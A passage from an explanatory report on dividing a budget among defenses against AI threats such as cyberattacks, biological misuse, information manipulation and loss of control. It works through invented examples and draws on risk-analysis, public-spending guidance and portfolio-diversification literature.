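An average can also hide disagreement among the experts. If half the panel sees a 10 percent chance that the second threat would follow the first, and the other half sees an 80 percent chance, the average is 45 percent, which almost no one on the panel believes. The funder should then calculate the best budget under each view. The funder couldn't do this with many published studies. In 37 percent of the case studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed, the researchers didn't report how they had combined the experts' answers.

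### What the single probabilities already rule out

Even with no information about the link, a joint probability has limits. Let p and q be the chances of two events and j the chance of both. Both can't happen more often than the rarer one does, so j is at most the smaller of p and q. The chance that at least one happens is p + q − j, and since this can't exceed 1, j must be at least p + q − 1. Together with the fact that no probability is negative, this gives

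max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(p, q)

If two events each have a 10 percent chance of happening, the chance that both happen is between 0 and 10 percent, and the chance that at least one happens is between 10 and 20 percent.

This range is wide, but it may be enough to make a decision. In the earlier example of two 10 percent emergencies, suppose a second response team costs £3 million and prevents a loss of £100 million if both emergencies happen together. The team is then worth between nothing and £10 million. It pays for itself if the chance of both is above 3 percent, meaning that the second emergency accompanies the first more than 30 percent of the time.

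The experts no longer have to produce an exact number. If their answers range from 12 to 25 percent, the team isn't worth buying on any of their estimates. If the answers range from 20 to 50 percent, more research on this link could change the decision. A team that cost £12 million would not be worth buying at any level of correlation, so the funder wouldn't need to ask the experts.

### Dividing protection when the link is unknown

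*Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (Blanchet, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide protection when the planner knows each risk but not how the risks are linked. In its opening example, a city can afford to make two of three buildings safe from an earthquake. If it does, the unprotected one will collapse. If it instead spreads the protection evenly, each building has a one-third chance of collapsing, so the average number of collapses is still one. But depending on how the collapses are linked, the result could range from the certain loss of exactly one building to a one-third chance of losing all three.

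They prove that in this kind of model a more even division always widens the range of possible results. In another of their examples, three people have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of dying, and the planner measures harm by the square of the number of deaths. The average harm is between 2.5 and 2.9, depending on how the deaths are linked. If each person instead has a 50 percent chance of dying, the average harm is between 2.5 and 4.5. A planner who fears the worst link would prefer the unequal division, even though it is less fair.

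Fairness is a serious concern when the money protects people or regions, but less so when it is divided among threats, because there is no duty to fund defenses against each threat equally.

The conclusion can reverse depending on what counts as a disaster. Suppose a funder can either leave one threat with a 10 percent chance and another with a 30 percent chance, or leave both with a 20 percent chance.

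| Chances of the two threats | At least one strikes | Both strike |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 30–40% | 0–10% |
| 20% and 20% | 20–40% | 0–20% |

If either threat alone would be terminal, the even division is at least as good at both ends of the range. If harm requires both events, such as the failure of two layers of defense, the uneven division is at least as good. Blanchet and colleagues prove general versions of both results.

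Their model assumes that protection has no diminishing returns, but most defenses do have them. Suppose two threats each have a 40 percent chance of occurring, and each £10 million spent on a threat halves its chance. A funder with £20 million can cut one threat's chance to 10 percent or both to 20 percent. As in an earlier example, the funder counts one disaster as a loss of 100 and two together as 400.

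| Spending | Average loss if independent | Average loss if linked as strongly as possible |
|---|---|---|
| £20m on one threat | 58 | 70 |
| £10m on each | 48 | 80 |

Diminishing returns make the even split better when the threats are independent, but the other option is better when they are linked as strongly as possible. The two options are equally good when the chance of both threats occurring is halfway between its value under independence and its maximum. At that point, one threat would accompany the other 60 percent of the time under the even split. If every expert on a panel gives an estimate well below 60 percent, the panel can recommend splitting the money evenly without agreeing on a number.

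## A worked budget for four threats

Once a panel has agreed on its estimates, a funder can calculate a budget from them. This example divides 100 units of money among defenses against the four threats. All the inputs are invented, so the result illustrates the method and is not spending advice.

| Threat | Expected loss with no defense (L) | Scale of the defense (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 2 | 20 |
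| Biological | 5 | 40 |
| Manipulation of information | 1 | 20 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 50 |

An expected loss of 5 could be a 5 percent chance of losing 100. Spending x units on a threat lowers its expected loss from L to

L × e^(−x/s)

The scale s determines how much money a defense needs. Halving the loss takes about 0.69 × s, which is 14 units for cyber or manipulation, 28 for biology and 35 for loss of control. Halving it again costs the same amount. *Preference Elicitation and Robust Optimization with Multi-Attribute Quasi-Concave Choice Functions* (2018) also uses an exponential function for the effectiveness of spending, in a model that divides US homeland-security money among ten cities. The curve is convenient, but nobody has shown that defenses against AI threats follow it.

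### From marginal returns to a split

With these curves, the marginal return on a defense is

(L/s) × e^(−x/s)

At the best split, all funded defenses have the same marginal return, m, because otherwise moving a little money between them would lower the total loss. A defense whose very first unit achieves less than m gets nothing. Setting the expression above equal to m and solving for x gives the spending on each funded defense:

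x = s × ln[L/(s × m)]

The four amounts must add up to 100, and this determines m. Adding the four equations gives

ln m = [sum of s × ln(L/s) − 100]/(sum of s) = (−304.3 − 100)/130 = −3.11

so m is 0.0446.

| Threat | Return on the first unit | Spending | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.100 | 16 | 0.89 |
| Biological | 0.125 | 41 | 1.78 |
| Manipulation | 0.050 | 2 | 0.89 |
| Loss of control | 0.100 | 40 | 2.23 |

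The total expected loss is 5.80, compared with 13 with no defense and 6.57 if each threat gets 25 units. (Amounts here and below are rounded, so they may not add up exactly.)

Cyber defense and loss-of-control defense start with the same marginal return, but loss-of-control defense gets two and a half times as much money because its returns fall more slowly. Manipulation gets its first unit only when the budget passes 85, because until then every other funded defense has a marginal return above 0.05. The British package also has no line for manipulation, but in this example the only reason is the number chosen for its expected loss.

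The common marginal return also helps check the size of the whole budget. The last unit of money prevents 0.0446 units of loss, so it is worth spending only if the funder would pay at least 22 units of money to avoid one unit of loss.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) derives the same rule for dividing a security budget, including the case in which some areas get nothing. The formula works only if the benefits of spending in each area are separate. A safeguard that blocks AI help with both hacking and pathogens breaks that condition, and so does a cyber defense that drives attackers toward biology. In either case, the funder has to minimize the total loss with those effects included instead of using the formula.

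### When the defenses share a weakness

Now let one shared cause, such as the failure of an AI model that every program uses, disable all four defenses 20 percent of the time. The loss is then 13 in a fifth of cases and 5.80 in the rest:

0.2 × 13 + 0.8 × 5.80 = 7.24

The best split stays the same. The shared cause multiplies every marginal return by 0.8, so returns that were equal before are still equal.

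Suppose the funder can spend 10 units to cut the chance of this failure from 20 to 5 percent. The other 90 units then leave a loss of 6.26 when the defenses work, and the expected loss is

0.05 × 13 + 0.95 × 6.26 = 6.60

This is a clear improvement on 7.24, and the funder could pay up to 23 units for the same cut before losing by it. At 10 units, the purchase is worthwhile if it brings the chance of failure below 14.5 percent.

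The gain comes from making four defenses more reliable with one payment, not from making their failures independent. If each defense failed 20 percent of the time for a separate reason, the expected loss would also be 7.24. Spending 10 units to make the failures independent, while each defense still failed 20 percent of the time, would raise the loss to 7.61 because less money would be left for the defenses.

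A cause that disables only some of the defenses does change the split. If it disables only the cyber and manipulation defenses, their returns fall by a fifth while returns on the other two stay the same, so money moves to biology and loss of control.

| Case | Cyber | Biological | Manipulation | Loss of control | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | 16 | 41 | 2 | 40 | 5.80 |
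| Cause disables all four | 16 | 41 | 2 | 40 | 7.24 |
| The same, after paying 10 to reduce it | 15 | 38 | 1 | 37 | 6.60 |
| Cause disables cyber and manipulation defenses | 13 | 44 | 0 | 43 | 6.02 |

The new split in the last row hardly matters, though. A funder that overlooked the cause and kept the original split would have an expected loss of 6.04 instead of 6.02. Finding a way to remove the cause would be a much better use of an analyst's time than recalculating the shares.

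### When one defense has a threshold

With the smooth curves, we assume that even 2 units buy some protection. If we instead replace the curve for loss of control with a threshold at 60 units, the defense does nothing below that amount and removes 80 percent of the loss at or above it.

As with S-shaped returns, the funder has to compare the best budget that includes the defense with the best one that leaves it out.

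| Budget | Choice | Cyber | Biological | Manipulation | Loss of control | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fund it | 10 | 30 | 0 | 60 | 5.57 |
| 100 | Leave it out | 26 | 61 | 12 | 0 | 7.15 |
| 60 | Fund it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 9.00 |
| 60 | Leave it out | 16 | 41 | 2 | 0 | 8.55 |

The funder should buy the loss-of-control defense with a budget of 100 units but not with 60, even though 60 would be enough to buy it. The best choice changes at a budget of about 66 units, where loss-of-control spending jumps from nothing to 60 and the other three threats lose nearly all their funding.

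In this case, an equal split gives 25 units to loss of control, where they have no effect. The total loss is 8.54, about 50% more than under the best budget.

The funder doesn't need an exact figure for how well the defense works. With 100 units, the defense is worth paying for if it removes at least 48 percent of the loss. If it removes 80 percent, the threshold could be as high as 82 units. An expert who doubts the 80 percent figure but is confident that the true figure is above 60 percent therefore has no reason to object to the budget.

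### When two terminal threats coincide

In the base case, threat correlation makes no difference, because the losses add up and each defense affects only one threat. It matters if two of the threats are terminal. Suppose a biological catastrophe and loss of control each have a 5 percent chance of happening, and either one would destroy everything, for a loss of 100. A second catastrophe can't add to that loss. Write u for the share of biological catastrophes that get past the defense, v for the same share for loss of control, and j for the chance that both threats arise with no defense. If the two defenses fail independently, the expected loss from this pair is

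5u + 5v − 100 × j × u × v

The last term removes the double counting. It is tiny if the threats are independent, because j is then 0.25 percent, but j rises to 5 percent if they always coincide.

| How the two terminal threats are linked | Cyber | Biological | Manipulation | Loss of control | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 41 | 3 | 40 | 5.76 |
| Each accompanies the other half the time | 19 | 37 | 6 | 38 | 5.37 |
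| Always together | 26 | 30 | 12 | 32 | 4.85 |

In this example, correlation shifts 19 units from the two worst threats to the two milder ones. When the two worst threats always occur together, a defense against one helps only if the defense against the other also works, while the benefit of cyber defense doesn't depend on another defense in this way.

Each defense also depends on the other, which creates something like a threshold. If the threats always coincide and the budget is below about 80 units, the best plan spends nothing on either defense. Many people would find it hard to accept leaving the worst outcomes unaddressed because preventing them together is too expensive. A better option is to make the circumstances behind both catastrophes less likely. In the model, an action that made them 10 percent less likely would be worth about 15 of the 100 units.

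The assumption that the two threats always occur together is extreme. If each occurs in half of the cases where the other does, the budget for each of the four threats is within 4 units of what it would be if the threats were independent. A funder that expects a moderate link can therefore start with the calculation that assumes independence and focus on the other inputs.

### Testing the inputs

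The Treasury's guide to judging public spending, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), calls for analysts to test how a result changes when the main assumptions change. It also calls for switching values, the values at which a change in an assumption would stop the preferred option from being the best use of the money. The 66-unit budget and the 48 percent effectiveness above are both switching values.

The most uncertain input is probably the expected loss from loss of control, which has never happened on a large scale. The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling this estimate.

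| Expected loss from loss of control | Best split (cyber, biological, manipulation, loss of control) | Expected loss at the best split | Expected loss at the original split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 21, 52, 8, 19 | 4.44 | 4.68 |
| 5 | 16, 41, 2, 40 | 5.80 | 5.80 |
| 10 | 10, 29, 0, 60 | 7.59 | 8.03 |

The best amount to spend on loss of control ranges from 19 to 60 units across the three cases, but a funder that used the original split in either of the other two cases would have a loss only 5 or 6 percent above the lowest possible. Near the best split, the last unit of money does almost the same good whichever threat it is spent on, so a moderate mistake in the split adds little to the loss. The results of the test should therefore include both the range, which shows how uncertain the best split is, and the added loss, which shows how much that uncertainty matters.

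Analysts also tend to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits, which *The Green Book 2026* calls optimism bias. It tells them to adjust both estimates accordingly, using their organization's past errors as a guide. If all four defenses need 25 percent more money than planned to achieve the same cut, the best split becomes 16, 43, 0 and 40, which is nearly the same as before, but the expected loss rises from 5.80 to 6.76.

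Estimates distort the split when they are more optimistic for some programs than for others. If only the loss-of-control defense costs twice what its supporters said, its best share falls from 40 units to 27. A funder should check the estimates for the newest kinds of defense most carefully, because they have the shortest record of past errors.

### Signs of false precision

The exact solution gives cyber defense 16.14 units, but rounding the whole budget to 15, 40, 5 and 40 raises the expected loss only from 5.80 to 5.81. The inputs aren't precise enough to justify using decimals or insisting on 16 units rather than 15.

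A very small allocation is another reason for caution. Spending the 2 units on manipulation rather than on the other threats lowers the expected loss by less than 0.01, and 2 units might be too little to run a useful program. If the smallest useful program costs 10 units, the funder has to choose between 10 and nothing. On these curves, that program becomes worthwhile once the expected loss from manipulation exceeds 1.16. The assumed value is 1, and no panel of experts could tell 1 from 1.16. So the calculation can't settle whether to fund defense against manipulation, and the funder should say openly that it decided on other grounds.

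Probabilities can make an analysis look more exact than it is. *The Green Book 2026* says that methods which need a probability for each scenario can introduce "spurious accuracy." The same can happen when an analyst turns an expert's "fairly likely" into 0.37 and keeps both digits throughout the calculation. A reader can check for this by asking where each input came from and how wide the experts' range was. If the report gives only a single value for each input, the reader can't tell whether a reasonable change in the inputs would alter the budget split.

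*The Green Book 2026* also says that analysts should use summary measures such as benefit-cost ratios to compare ways of meeting the same objective, not proposals with different objectives. This is a problem for a budget that puts closed hospitals, epidemics and deceived voters on one scale. A funder can treat reducing harm from AI as the shared objective of all four defenses only if it has decided how much a deceived electorate matters compared with a death. The expected loss of 1 for manipulation depends on that decision but doesn't show it. If the funder published the weighting separately, people who disagree with it could see how much it affects the result.

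### Could an equal split do just as well?

In finance, optimized portfolios have a poor record when investors have to estimate the inputs. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 14 optimizing models with an equal split across the assets, using seven sets of real returns. None of the models was consistently better than the equal split.

The main measure was the Sharpe ratio, a portfolio's average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by its standard deviation. An earlier draft, *1/N* (2006), gives monthly figures for Markowitz's method with no adjustment for estimation error. "With hindsight" means that the portfolio was chosen and judged using the same returns.

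| Assets | Optimized, with hindsight | Optimized, on later returns | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors of the US stock market | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| National stock indexes | 0.21 | −0.07 | 0.13 |
| US stocks grouped by size and value | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Optimizing with perfect knowledge would have roughly doubled or tripled the ratio in two of these three cases, but optimizing with estimates from the previous ten years did worse than an equal split in all three.

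The draft explains this with two assets that each have a true expected return of 8 percent and a standard deviation of 20 percent, with a correlation of 0.99 between them. The best portfolio splits the money equally between them. If an investor wrongly estimates the first asset's return at 9 percent, the formula treats that small error as a large opportunity and recommends putting 635 percent of the money into the first asset and betting 535 percent against the second.

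DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that, with values typical of the US stock market, Markowitz's method would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data for 25 assets, and 6,000 months (500 years) for 50, before it could be expected to beat the equal split. Investors commonly use 5 or 10 years of data. Errors in estimating expected returns did much more damage than errors in estimating how the assets move together.

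Later work has mostly supported the finding but narrowed it. Gelmini and Uberti's *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark* (2024) repeated the study with returns up to 2023. Again, no strategy beat the equal split on every dataset, but more strategies beat it on some. For one group of US stocks, the plain optimized portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.42, compared with 0.19 for the equal split.

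Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame the short samples, which often produce implausible expectations. They found that optimized portfolios usually won when the inputs came from longer records or even from simple but plausible assumptions. Allen, Lizieri and Satchell (2019), in *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization*, found that investors with only modest forecasting ability benefit substantially from optimizing.

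### Trying the equal split on the four threats

A similar test of the four-threat budget treats the invented inputs as true and makes each of the funder's four estimates of expected loss either too high or too low by the same factor. For each of the 16 combinations of errors, the funder optimizes the budget using the wrong estimates, and the true inputs determine the resulting loss. The equal split uses no estimates, so its loss is always 6.57.

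| Error in each estimate | Average loss with the optimized budget | Combinations in which it beats the equal split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.80 | — |
| Factor of 1.5 | 6.10 | 16 of 16 |
| Factor of 2 | 6.64 | 7 of 16 |

Optimizing is always better when the estimates are off by a factor of 1.5, but slightly worse on average when they are off by a factor of 2. Experts on AI risk often disagree by much more than that.

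A budget halfway between the optimized split and the equal one does better than either. Its average loss is 6.28 when the errors are a factor of 2, and it beats the equal split in 14 of the 16 combinations. Yuan and Zhou (2024), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, similarly found that investors do better by mixing the equal split with an estimated portfolio than by using the equal split alone, when the number of assets is small relative to the amount of data. A funder has few threats but almost no data, so their proof doesn't cover its case. But the reason for mixing is similar, since an average of the two budgets avoids the worst mistakes of each.

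In other ways, the comparison with investing makes optimizing look worse than it is. A funder can't spend −535 percent of its budget on a defense, and diminishing returns discourage it from spending everything on one defense. Estimating a return at 9 percent instead of 8 is an error of one-eighth. An error of the same proportion in the expected loss from cyberattacks would move only about 2 units of the budget.

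The equal split also does well here partly because the invented threats aren't very different. If one threat had a hundred times the expected loss of another, giving them the same money would be hard to justify. As the threshold case showed, an equal split can also leave a defense with too little money to work.

There is also no natural way to count threats. If a department listed attacks on hospitals and attacks on power stations as separate threats, an equal split over five headings would give cyber defense 40 units. Assuming the same curves, the expected loss would rise from 6.57 to 7.02, although the danger had not changed. Investors face some of this problem when they choose which assets to list, but a department can redraw its headings whenever it likes, and a program's supporters have a reason to ask for more headings.

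An equal split is still a useful check on a finished budget. If the optimized budget does much better than the equal split under every plausible set of inputs, the analysis was worth doing. If the advantage disappears when one expert changes one estimate, the funder should move partway toward equal shares or choose between the budgets on other grounds.

### A published model for comparison

The closest published example is the Iowa model by Akbari and MacKenzie, which chooses among 52 projects against 16 hazards. Like the four-threat budget, it minimizes expected loss and assumes that defenses work independently of each other. Its returns also diminish in the same way. If each top-graded Iowa project cost 10 units, its usual 20 percent cut would match the exponential curve with a scale of about 45.

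The Iowa model, however, chooses whole projects, so a larger budget can exclude a project that a smaller one included. With $600,000, it picks four projects, including a $16,000 one that helps communities join a flood-insurance rating program. With $700,000, it drops that project and adds two others, technical help for flood-prone towns and better warning systems. The $16,000 project no longer fits in the remaining money, but someone who saw only the list might conclude that it had become less useful.

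Iowa's projects also often cover several hazards. Backup power, for example, helps in nine of the 16. The model tends to favor such projects, especially when Akbari and MacKenzie assume much worse consequences for every hazard. The four-threat budget leaves out such projects because it gives each threat its own defense. A funder with a list of real programs should follow Iowa and record every threat that each program reduces.

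Akbari and MacKenzie tested their budgets by changing the effectiveness of the projects and solving the model again, a method others could copy. With a budget of $20 million and less effective projects, the model replaced two expensive flood and drought projects with ten cheaper ones. Across the tests, they estimate that 70 to 80 percent of the chosen projects would stay the same if the state's letter grades are right. A minister could commit to those projects first and keep debating the rest.

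They also compared their total with the US National Risk Index. Without human disease, their expected loss is $903 million a year, close to the index's $842 million for natural hazards in Iowa. This is some reassurance, but the Iowa model also includes bombings, derailments and bridge failures, which aren't natural hazards. The totals could also be close because errors in different places cancelled out.

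Most of the Iowa inputs have a firmer basis than any input for AI threats. The state had nine severe winter storms in 44 years, so the model gives such a storm about a 20 percent chance each year. No similar record exists for loss of control. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* proposes to fill part of the gap in data on AI threats by breaking a cyberattack into steps and estimating how much AI helps with each. This could show which step is hardest for attackers, and therefore where a defender's money would reduce risk most. The method would improve the cyber row of the budget sooner than the others.

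The Iowa model treats its estimates of costs, consequences and effectiveness as certain within each run. The models in *Risk-adjusted budget allocation models with application in homeland security* (Hu, Homem-de-Mello and Mehrotra, 2011) build in an aversion to risk and allow for uncertainty about how much weight the decision maker gives to each kind of harm. This suits a funder whose trustees can't agree on how to compare deaths with economic damage. But the extra mathematics doesn't make up for missing information about the threats. A funder with weak estimates may learn more by solving a simple model twenty times with different inputs than by solving a sophisticated one once.
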